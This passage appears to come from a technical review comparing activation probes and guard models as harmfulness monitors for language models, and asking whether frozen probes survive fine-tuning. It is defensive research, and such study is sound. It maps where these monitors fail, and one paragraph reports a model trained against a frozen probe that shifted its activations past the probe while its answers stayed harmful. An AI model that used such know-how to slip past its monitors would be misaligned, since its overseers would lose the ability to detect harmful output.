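The probe learned its direction from labelled OmniCompliance cases. The guards learned from general safety data, with OmniCompliance examples used only to set their thresholds. Other results from the same experiments suggest that this difference explains much of the probe's lead.

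A classifier trained on word counts, using the probe's training labels, scores 0.896 on this corpus. It beats WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, and is only 0.012 below Qwen3Guard. So a classifier with no language model can beat most of the guards on this corpus if only it has in-domain labels.

SIREN is the opposite case. It is a small neural network that takes the same model's activations as the probe but was trained on roughly 100,000 safety examples. It scored 0.697, so access to activations was not enough. GradSafe, which compares a model's gradients on a new text with its gradients on reference examples, scored 0.564 when the references were safety examples and 0.908 when they were sixteen pairs of compliance cases.

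Sadhu and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the guards on the compliance cases. Their comparison therefore shows what a company gains by fitting a probe to its own labels instead of using a guard as shipped, but not whether a probe or a guard would perform better if both were trained on the same labels.

They had also committed to a stricter test before running any experiments. The probe had to beat the best of several simple baselines in at least 12 of the 20 regulatory domains, by a margin that was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. It did so in only 11, so it failed. The baselines included word counts, keywords, text length, the model's own yes-or-no verdict, and directions fitted for other purposes.

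The strongest baseline was a direction fitted to separate positive from negative movie reviews. It averaged 0.914 and was the best baseline in 14 domains. This may be because descriptions of violations sound like bad news. On European data protection law, the probe scored 0.863 and the movie-review direction scored 0.862.

An earlier calculation gave 13 passing domains because a mistake in the code left out the sentiment baseline and a rounding error let one domain pass. The size of the margin, which averaged 0.027 over the best baseline in each domain, matters more than falling one domain short. Some of the nine failures came from small test sets or from baselines already near the maximum score, but two domains failed with 100 test pairs each and baselines that left room for improvement.

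### Test sets that neither monitor has seen

Sadhu and colleagues compared the two methods on more equal terms in an experiment that held out each of eleven datasets in turn. A classifier based on word counts went through the same procedure as the probe, and both had a mean AUROC of 0.728.

The probe and word counts tie on average, but their scores differ widely on individual datasets. The probe scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523 when OmniCompliance was held out, while the probe scored 0.549 and word counts 0.865 when the TRIDENT law questions were held out. Word counts scored higher on six of the eleven datasets, and without OmniCompliance they would average 0.749 and the probe 0.723.

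The tie also depends on the size of the monitored model. Sadhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, and the probe's average rose to 0.761 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.758 on Llama-3.1-8B. The word-count classifier's score is the same whichever model is monitored, so these probes lead it by about 0.03.

The same paper includes the guards' scores on four of the datasets, so we can compare the probe and the guards when neither had labels from the test source. The guards are again in response mode.

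| Test set | Probe, own labels | Probe, set held out | Word counts, set held out | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.976 | 0.783 | 0.523 | 0.875 | 0.908 | 0.749 |
| TRIDENT finance | 0.837 | 0.737 | 0.836 | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.837 |
| TRIDENT law | 0.777 | 0.549 | 0.865 | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.778 |
| TRIDENT medicine | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.896 |

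The probe's in-domain score on OmniCompliance is 0.976 here rather than 0.952 because this experiment splits the data differently. Its test set has only 160 cases, so small differences in that row mean little.

Without labels from OmniCompliance, the probe falls behind Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Sadhu and colleagues say the held-out probe beats the deployed guards on this corpus, but they name only SIREN and Llama Guard 3 in its weaker prompt mode. On the TRIDENT sets, WildGuard did better than even the probe with in-domain labels.

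Tests on harmful prompts are more relevant to the medical assistant than regulatory cases. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction on seven safety datasets and applied it to three others that share no data with the first seven.

| Test set | Probe fitted on safety data | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.931 | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.917 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.767 | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.799 |
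| JailbreakBench | 0.649 | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.941 |

The larger guards clearly outperform the probe on all three. The probe read a model with only 1 billion parameters and was trained on seven datasets with far fewer labels than the roughly 87,000 used to train WildGuard. The guards may also have an advantage if their makers trained them on similar public prompts, which is hard to rule out. Still, a company without its own labelled examples can expect a good guard to beat a probe fitted on public data.

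### Harmful words in harmless prompts

Classifiers that count words do well on many test sets because the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics. XSTest avoids this by pairing prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a person and a harmless one about killing a Python process. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest's 450 prompts and always tested them on types of prompt absent from training. The text-only classifiers were trained on the same prompts, and the best of them used sequences of three to five characters instead of whole words.

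Tsatsos then applied both to prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark made by others. It has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 prompts that its moderation process judged safe even though they sound harmful.

| Monitor | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmful-sounding but benign OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
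| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

(The 0.728 in the last row has nothing to do with the 0.728 of Sadhu and colleagues.)

On XSTest, the probes lead by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the lead ranges from 0.03 to 0.20, and the confidence intervals overlap for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes therefore use something beyond the words of a prompt, but less than the XSTest results alone would suggest. The small training set also favours the probes, because a text-only classifier has to learn which words matter from 450 prompts, while a probe starts from a model that has already learned a lot about language.

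The flagging rates use the probes' default threshold, a score of zero. At that threshold, the probes catch 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and flag at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. The false alarms therefore come mainly from harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the medical assistant will receive many like the doctor's question about fentanyl and midazolam.

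Guards have the same problem. On the same 1,319 prompts, Sadhu and colleagues found that WildGuard flagged 75% and Qwen3Guard 57%. Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters flagged none, but a monitor that almost never flags anything would get the same result. Their own compliance probe flagged 33% of these prompts, but it also flagged 18% of ordinary instructions, while WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each flagged 0.3% or less of those. A monitor's false-positive rate on one kind of benign prompt is therefore weak evidence of its rate on another.

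Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *False Sense of Security*. According to Tsatsos, their probes for malicious inputs relied on trigger words and instruction phrasing, and simple classifiers based on word counts matched them. Both kinds of classifier failed on new distributions. David and Fomin add that such probes had scored over 98% on data similar to their training data. The OR-Bench results partly support the negative conclusion. The probes there lost more AUROC than the text-only classifier but still scored higher.

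The drop in probes' performance on new sources varies. David and Fomin cite an earlier study by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) when the test dataset was absent from training. That study found that the classifiers' reliance on features peculiar to each dataset did not cause the drop. Such shortcuts are a reason to distrust high scores on familiar data, but they don't fully explain poor performance on unfamiliar data.

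### A result that favours probes

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on Gemma 3 27B with guard models and with general chat models instructed to act as safety classifiers. The test set was WildGuardMix, which contains harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. F1 scores are percentages.

| Monitor | F1 on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|
| Best probe, about 1.4 million parameters | 88.5 |
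| Linear probe, 5,377 parameters | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.2 |
| o3-mini | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 76.9 |
| ShieldGemma (2B), at its best threshold | 69.9 |

The probe, with 5,377 parameters, beat an 8-billion-parameter guard by ten points, but the probes had been trained on WildGuardMix's own training set of about 87,000 examples and the other monitors had not. Oldfield and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. They point out that nobody had fine-tuned the chat models for this kind of data and that they had put little effort into the instructions they gave those models. The table also leaves out WildGuard, which came from the same project as the dataset and would have been the natural comparison.

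In the paper's other tests, linear probes scored lower on less familiar data. A probe at a slightly earlier layer of the same model had an F1 of 97.8 on prompts set aside at random from the training set, and 88.0 on WildGuardMix's own test set. The linear probe from the table had an F1 of only 46.3 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot.

The drop on ToxicChat looks worse than it is, because only about 7% of its prompts are toxic. The probe caught 79% of them and flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. Of the 5,083 prompts, it flagged about 290 correctly and 590 incorrectly, a precision of 33%. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts, the same rates would give 86%. F1 scores are therefore not comparable across datasets with different shares of harmful prompts, whereas true- and false-positive rates are.

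Different definitions of harm add to the false flags. ToxicChat labels a request for a love story in which the girl dies as harmless, but the more complex probes tested by Oldfield and colleagues flagged it. The researchers consider such flags reasonable under the WildGuardMix standard. The same allowance should apply to Llama Guard 3's results on WildGuardMix, because its makers designed it around a different list of categories. Some of the ten-point gap is probably due to disagreement about what is harmful rather than a failure to recognise harm.

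Probes don't always perform best at strict thresholds either. David and Fomin report that, at a 1% false-positive rate on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% and the best language-model monitor caught about 55%.

### Which data can stand in for one's own

A company that can't label enough of its own traffic has to use labels from other datasets. To see which labels transfer, Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction on each of the eleven datasets and tested it on all the others. They grouped the datasets into two families, compliance (OmniCompliance and the three TRIDENT sets) and safety (the other seven).

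| Labels come from | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.849 |
| Another dataset in the same data family | 0.70 |
| A dataset in the other data family | 0.53 |

Pooling all the data from one family didn't help with the other. A direction fitted on all four compliance sets averaged 0.552 on the safety sets, and one fitted on all seven safety sets averaged 0.476 on the compliance sets. Sadhu and colleagues advise fitting a probe on data from the family it will monitor.

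Their detailed results suggest that "compliance" is too broad a family for this advice, because OmniCompliance resembles the safety datasets more than it resembles the TRIDENT compliance datasets. The direction from the safety sets had an AUROC of 0.784 on OmniCompliance, but only 0.294 on TRIDENT's finance questions and 0.314 on its law questions. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that most positive-negative pairs are ranked in the wrong order. A probe fitted on OmniCompliance averaged 0.64 on the safety sets and 0.49 on the TRIDENT sets.

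Directions transferred very well between subjects within TRIDENT. The direction from the law questions scored 0.935 on the medical questions, slightly higher than the direction from the medical questions themselves (0.916). A shared format may be part of the reason. Word counts scored 0.910 on TRIDENT and beat the probe on two of its three subjects, so the texts contain surface cues that a probe could also use.

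The company therefore can't tell from a dataset's name or subject whether its labels will carry over. A dataset of medical questions might transfer worse to the assistant's users than a general safety set. A small labelled sample of the company's own prompts, kept only for testing, would show which candidate works best.

### Swapping the rule

A monitor for compliance should compare a case with a rule. To test whether their probe does this, Sadhu and colleagues changed the rule in each text and refitted the probe.

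| Text given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Case with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Case with no rule | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Rule with no case | 0.563 |

Deleting the rule or replacing it with an irrelevant one made no difference. This result alone is inconclusive, because most of the cases sound like violations or like good conduct regardless of the rule, so the probe could classify them without using it.

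They therefore built a test in which the case alone doesn't show whether the rule was broken. One rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and on dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Using simplified checks on a dormant account with $2,500 breaks this rule if the account is retail but not if it is institutional. A second rule swaps the two limits, which reverses both answers. Every rule and every case appears equally often with each label, so a classifier that uses only word counts scores exactly 0.5.

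The probes fitted on OmniCompliance scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on this test, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored between 0.50 and 0.52, but they classify texts using fixed categories and are not given the rule, so they could not have done better. Latent Policy Guard, which is given the rule, scored 0.535.

Latent Policy Guard's errors are the most informative because they show that it could find the right rule without applying it. The guard correctly identified the relevant rule's position in its list more than 90% of the time. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced the broken rule with its permissive counterpart, only 7.1% of the guard's verdicts changed from unsafe to safe, although all of them should have. Deleting the broken rule changed 44.5%.

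Fitting new probes on the bank-style examples helped only a little, with a best AUROC of 0.670. A Llama-3.1-8B judge scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token. When it could reason step by step before answering, it scored 0.849 on a sample of 160 cases.

Both kinds of monitor thus seem to detect whether something looks like a violation in general, rather than whether it breaks the particular rule. This may be enough for plainly harmful requests. However, if the medical assistant may discuss lethal doses with clinicians but not with the public, the company can't expect to enforce that distinction by writing it into a guard's policy or into the text that a probe scores.

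## Whether an unchanged probe still separates harmful from benign prompts

The comparisons so far kept the monitored model fixed. Suppose the company has a working probe on its chat model and replaces that model with its medical fine-tune. To test whether the probe still works, the company can freeze it, run the same labelled prompts through both models, and compare the AUROC of the two sets of scores. AUROC only measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, so the false-positive rate at the old threshold can change a lot even when the AUROC doesn't.

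In the earlier example with four harmful and five benign prompts, fine-tuning raised every score by 0.8 and the AUROC stayed at 0.95. Suppose fine-tuning had instead lowered the weakest harmful prompt's score from 0.2 to −0.1 and raised the other eight by 0.8. That prompt would outscore two benign prompts instead of four. Harmful prompts would score higher in only 17 of the 20 harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC would be 0.85.

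Two preprints that ran this test seem to contradict each other. Duan reported in June 2026 that fine-tuning often spoils a frozen probe. Tsatsos reported in October 2026 that frozen probes kept working after much heavier retraining.

### Twelve updates to two chat models

Duan started from two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and fitted probes for four tasks:

- Harmfulness: harmful against harmless prompts from WildGuardMix.
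- Privacy: texts with and without personal information.
- High-stakes: synthetic prompts from matched templates, with high or low stakes.
- Refusal-compliance: the unsafe and safe prompts of XSTest.

Each task had at most 1,000 examples, and 70% of them were used for training. The probes read the last token of the prompt at six fixed layers, from 4 to 24. At each layer, Duan trained five probes on different subsets of the training examples.

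The twelve updates were five quantisation methods, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters were trained for general instruction following, safe refusals and removing personal information. Three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen. This left 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training subset, which Duan calls cells. Before the main run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

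| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter attached | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, adapter merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Big drops were much rarer with quantisation than with fine-tuning at every cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07. Fewer than 7% of the quantised cells had one, compared with more than 35% for each kind of adapter. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning can change it. The probe failed in almost exactly the same cells whether the adapter was attached or merged, so how the server applies an adapter makes almost no difference.

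The higher rate for QLoRA is harder to interpret because some of the ten-point gap could come from the training data. The only QLoRA adapter was trained to give safe refusals, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of data. Duan attributes the higher rate to training an adapter on an already quantised model.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of cells suggests. All the fine-tuned cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model, and six of them appear again in the merged rows. When Duan trained the safety adapter from three random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024. The repeated runs rule out the possibility that the result came from one unusual run, but the variation between them isn't small compared with a typical loss of 0.037.

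### Differences between tasks

Results varied about as much across tasks as across updates. The last column of this table isn't in Duan's paper but is calculated from its counts. Quantised models make up one third of each task's cells but account for only 16 of the 768 big drops, so the rates for fine-tuned models must be higher than the overall rates.

| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops, all cells | Big drops, fine-tuned cells |
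|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

Duan offers two reasons why the privacy probes are fragile. First, whether a text contains an actual phone number or address is a narrow, surface-level property, which the model may encode in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Second, one of the adapters, in both its attached and merged forms, directly retrained how the model handles personal information. The second reason can't fully explain the fragility, because in a follow-up experiment the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC under each of three adapters, including adapters trained for safety.

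The training data mattered more for the harmfulness probes. They lost only 0.017 under the privacy adapter, and safety training caused most of the damage. Medical text may affect them more like the privacy data does, since it doesn't teach the model to refuse, but none of the adapters used medical text. A company that mixes refusal examples into its medical data to keep the assistant safe may damage its harmfulness probe more than a company that doesn't.

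AUROC also understates the loss for a monitor set to flag few benign prompts. The median harmfulness probe lost 0.024 AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Detection at that rate depends on how the highest-scoring prompts are ranked, while AUROC averages over the ranking of all prompts.

Fine-tuning may degrade probes that read the model's response more than probes that read the prompt. In a check on 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for response-side probes and by 0.030 for prompt-side probes. The sample is small, but a larger drop for response-side probes makes sense because fine-tuning trains the model's responses directly.

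### Distilled and chat versions of four base models

Tsatsos trained probes on four pretrained base models and applied them unchanged to two variants of each: the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from that base and the developer's own chat model. All models received the prompts without a chat template, so every variant processed the same tokens as its base model.

The table gives the change in AUROC from the base model to the variant. The probes never saw OR-Bench in training.

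| Source model | XSTest, distilled | XSTest, chat | OR-Bench, distilled | OR-Bench, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.011 | +0.017 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.003 | +0.027 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.010 | +0.006 | −0.015 | +0.011 |

Most of these changes are gains, and none is close to a loss of 0.05. However, XSTest has only 450 prompts, so the estimates are imprecise. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger because the test folds share most of their training prompts. It is stronger evidence that the result is the same for all four models and holds on OR-Bench.

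The loss on a particular kind of prompt can also be much larger than the average. With the layer fixed at 17, the Llama probe lost 0.019 on average after distillation, but 0.125 on the prompts about historical events. A company that cares about one kind of request should test that kind separately.

A frozen probe can also be compared with a new probe trained on the variant. On XSTest, the new probe scored higher in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, so the frozen probes did lose some performance. The loss is easy to miss because the variants were generally easier to probe than their base models, which offset it. On OR-Bench, the new probe wasn't always better. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the new probe scored 0.735 and the frozen probe 0.763.

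In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested the probes on models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. These models' activations barely differed from the base models', and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left them out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works on a changed model. The run was also less well documented than the rest.

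### Public releases and controlled fine-tunes

Shire and Kim mainly studied thresholds, but they also report the AUROC of each frozen probe before and after the update. They used 16 updates between public models, two of them tested on two datasets, which gives 18 results. The largest change in either direction was 0.0058. These are five of the 18:

| Update | Test data | AUROC before | AUROC after |
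|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tune | WildGuardMix | 0.973 | 0.976 |

Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are public datasets of prompts labelled for safety. None of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria. The result doesn't depend on the probe being linear. The score of a small neural network on the same activations changed by at most 0.0079 in the nine results where it was tried.

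Shire and Kim also trained their own LoRA adapters, which allows a closer comparison with Duan. They fine-tuned the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model on each of three datasets, one of general instructions (Alpaca) and two for safety (HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF), for 25, 100 or 400 steps. Over these nine runs, the median change in AUROC was about −0.009. The worst was −0.047, after 25 steps on HH-harmless, although that dataset contained some of the evaluation prompts. The results didn't support their prediction that longer training would cause larger drops in AUROC.

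### What could reconcile the results

The three studies built their probes differently and applied different updates:

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source models | Two chat models | Four base models | Base and chat models |
| Updates | Quantisation, LoRA, QLoRA | Distillation, instruction tuning | Public releases, post-training steps, LoRA |
| Tokens | Last token | Average of the last eight | Average of all tokens, or of the user's |
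| Layer | Six fixed layers | Best on training prompts | Best on held-out prompts |
| Training prompts per probe | Up to about 600 | 375 or 400 | 3,200 |
| Regularisation (C) | Not stated | 1 | 0.001 or 0.003 |
| Test data | Four tasks | XSTest, OR-Bench | Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix |

Tsatsos's and Duan's results conflict less when compared on the same test data. Tsatsos's main dataset, XSTest, is the one on which Duan's probes were most stable. On XSTest, the two studies' results are roughly consistent, and fine-tuning seldom lowers a probe's AUROC by much.

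The choice of data can't explain everything, though. Duan's harmfulness task and 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 results use WildGuardMix. On that dataset, about half of Duan's fine-tuned cells had a big drop, whereas none of Shire and Kim's probes moved by more than 0.0058. Probes don't always hold up on XSTest either. Shire and Kim cite Bakker and Louizos's *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, in which ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on XSTest, averaged over layers, after a LoRA fine-tune of Qwen2.5 on only 256 or 512 refusal examples.

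The size of the update explains little of the damage to probes. Distillation on 800,000 examples is a much heavier intervention than a LoRA adapter, but it did less damage. LoRA alone isn't the cause either, because at the same rank of 16, Duan found a median loss of 0.037 and Shire and Kim found one of 0.009. The content of the fine-tuning data may matter more, since safety training caused most of the damage to Duan's harmfulness probes.

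The choice of layer probably accounts for some of the difference. Shire and Kim's 0.0058 is for the layer they would have deployed, whereas Duan's figures include all six layers. At the worst layer in any of Shire and Kim's base-model updates, the AUROC fell by 0.106. But large drops were uncommon in their data. In eight of the ten results they checked, no layer lost 0.05 or more. Tsatsos tested a difference-of-means probe at every layer and found no loss above 0.030. Duan's adapters damaged the probes at most depths, so choosing a better layer might not have prevented this.

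Token pooling is a more likely cause. Duan's probe uses only the final token of the chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to start its reply, and fine-tuning changes how the model replies. An average over many tokens depends less on that position. When Shire and Kim repeated their chat-model tests with the last position instead of the average, the change for OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning went from +0.003 to −0.048. This doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because they also reselected the layer and regularisation, and the input changed from raw text to a chat template with this update.

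Weak regularisation may also make probes more fragile. When Shire and Kim set C to 1, the loss at their worst layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. A weakly regularised probe can put large weights on coordinates that happened to help on its training prompts, so small changes in those coordinates can change its scores. But Tsatsos also used C = 1, with only about 400 training prompts, and those probes still separated harmful from benign prompts.

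None of the three studies varies all of these factors, so the disagreement remains open. Shire and Kim call the gap between their LoRA results and Duan's unexplained. Settling the disagreement would take an experiment that runs several kinds of probe on the same set of adapters. Until then, a company whose probe reads the last token of a chat prompt should take Duan's loss rates more seriously than a company whose probe averages over the user's tokens at a carefully chosen layer.

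### How far the direction turns

Tsatsos also measured how fine-tuning changes the activations themselves, by computing the difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts in the base model and in each variant. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, the angle between the base model's difference vector and the variant's would be 0°. The angle was 30° to 35° after distillation and 17° to 34° after instruction tuning.

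To test whether fine-tuning specifically targets the safety direction, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Under distillation, these turned about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length turned more in all four models. Distillation therefore seems to reorganise the activations in general, with no special effect on the safety direction.

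A rotation of 35° sounds serious, but a short calculation shows why it need not be. Assume that the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, whose means are d′σ apart. The number d′ measures how well the probe separates the classes. Now draw one unsafe and one safe prompt at random and subtract the safe score from the unsafe one. The difference is also normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ, because the variances of independent scores add up. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

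AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Solving for d′ gives

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Suppose the activations of each class form a round cloud with spread σ in every direction, and let Δ be the vector from the centre of the safe cloud to the centre of the unsafe one in the variant. The best probe points along Δ and has separation ‖Δ‖/σ. A frozen probe at an angle θ to Δ measures only the part of the gap along its own direction, ‖Δ‖ cos θ. Because the clouds are round, the spread along that direction is still σ, so the frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the best probe's separation.

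Suppose that a probe trained on the variant reaches an AUROC of 0.93 and that the frozen probe is 30° off:

1. The variant's own probe has d′ = √2 × 1.476 = 2.087.
2. The frozen probe keeps cos 30° = 0.866 of this, which is 1.807.
3. Its AUROC is Φ(1.807/√2) = Φ(1.278) ≈ 0.90.

A rotation of 30° thus lowers the AUROC by only about 0.03. By the same formula, the AUROC would be 0.92 at 17°, 0.89 at 35° and 0.77 at 60°. Moderate rotations reduce it much less than large ones because the cosine falls slowly at first.

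The frozen probes did even better than this on the distilled models:

| Source model | Rotation | Share predicted (cos θ) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is in directions perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, where it can't affect the score. Real activations don't form round clouds, and a logistic probe doesn't point exactly along the difference of means, so the prediction is only a reference point. The pattern is also weak evidence because it rests on four models, each with a wide margin of error, and the chat models showed no consistent difference from cos θ.

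The formula also helps explain how the AUROC can rise after a rotation. The probe on the Qwen2.5-14B base model had an AUROC of 0.899, which corresponds to a separation of 1.80. A new probe on the chat model reached 0.951, or a separation of 2.34. The frozen probe from the base model captured about 88% of this larger separation, which was still more than 1.80, so its AUROC rose to 0.926.

### How the starting AUROC affects Duan's results

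The same conversion implies that a fall of 0.05 in Duan's comparison of tasks corresponds to a larger turn for a probe that starts near 1 than for one that starts at 0.85. Under the round-cloud assumption, the refusal-compliance probe, which starts at 0.993, would have to turn by about 50° to lose 0.05, while the privacy probe, which starts at 0.848, would lose that much at 36°.

Converting the medians in Duan's table to d′ gives a rough measure of how much separation each task lost: about 31% for privacy, 12% for both harmfulness and high-stakes, and 8% for refusal-compliance. These figures combine medians over different cells and include the quantised models, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. Privacy still stands out, but the other three tasks are much closer together than they are in their big-drop rates of 36%, 21% and 8%.

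Tsatsos's probes showed almost no loss on XSTest, and a high starting point can't explain this because they started at only 0.88 to 0.93. They scored lower than Duan's partly because Tsatsos always tested them on types of prompt that weren't in their training data.

### Predicting which probes will fail

The angle between the old and new directions poorly predicts how much AUROC a probe loses. In Tsatsos's data, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the four largest rotations, and by +0.006 and +0.027 for the two smallest. Measuring the angle also requires labelled prompts and the variant's activations, which are enough to compute the AUROC directly.

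Duan tried to predict the loss before running the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the task, the layer, the probe's AUROC on the source model, and properties of its activations such as the distance between the class means. Duan tested how well they ranked cells by expected loss for a family of updates absent from their training data. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. If a company could recheck only 30% of its probes, choosing them by predicted loss would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops.

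The predictors did not clearly beat the table of averages on a model they weren't trained on (0.67 against 0.64), and with two models there was little data to learn from. The company's medical assistant would also be new to them. The method could help someone with dozens of probes decide which to recheck first, but a single probe is easier to test directly.

### Whether the signal has moved or disappeared

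A frozen probe can get worse for two reasons. The variant's activations may still separate harmful from benign prompts, but along a different direction (drift), or they may no longer separate them linearly (erasure). The company can re-fit the probe after drift, but no linear probe on that layer will work after erasure.

To test whether drift explained the drop in AUROC, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations. Across 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, if an update lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.87, a typical new probe would bring it back to 0.948. In Shire and Kim's experiments, where the frozen probes had lost little, refitting them with C = 1 raised AUROC by a median of only 0.002. Both results suggest that drift was the cause.

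A retrained probe's success doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning preserved the representation the old probe relied on. The variant still processes the prompt's text, so a new probe might detect harmfulness from different cues, such as particular words. Duan's other evidence is harder to explain this way. A linear map from the variant's activations to the source model's also restored the old probes, and it was fitted without labels, so it couldn't have learned new cues for harmfulness.

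*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes a much harsher case, in which the model is trained to satisfy the probe. The researchers started from chat models with no working refusal mechanism and used a harmfulness probe as part of the training signal. When they kept the probe frozen, the model learned to shift its activations across the probe's fixed boundary, but most of its answers stayed harmful. Harmfulness was still linearly readable from the activations, and updating the probe during training worked much better. Ordinary medical fine-tuning doesn't optimise against the monitor, but a company that uses its probe's scores as a training reward should no longer trust the frozen probe as a check on the result.

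### Other studies of base and chat models

Earlier work on what fine-tuning does inside a model mostly supports drift. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders trained on base models to the chat versions of those models. The dictionary of features stayed relevant, but the features activated in different contexts and with different strengths. According to Tsatsos, the base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse.

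An older autoencoder study by Kissane and colleagues, which Tsatsos also summarises, found an exception. On Mistral-7B, replacing the chat model's activations with a base dictionary's reconstruction preserved 98.85% of the model's performance at predicting the next word, almost the same as with a dictionary trained on the chat model. On the first Gemma 2B, however, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat activations poorly, so good transfer on one model doesn't guarantee it on another.

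Direct tests of probes also give mixed results. Tsatsos cites Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), who found that linear probes trained on base models often work on the chat versions. But according to Shire and Kim, Das and Fioretto lost accuracy at most layers when they moved probes from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version, and recommend retraining probes after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim tested a harmfulness probe on the same pair of models, and its AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.913. One possible reason for the difference is that Das and Fioretto were monitoring privacy, which was also by far the most fragile task in Duan's benchmark.

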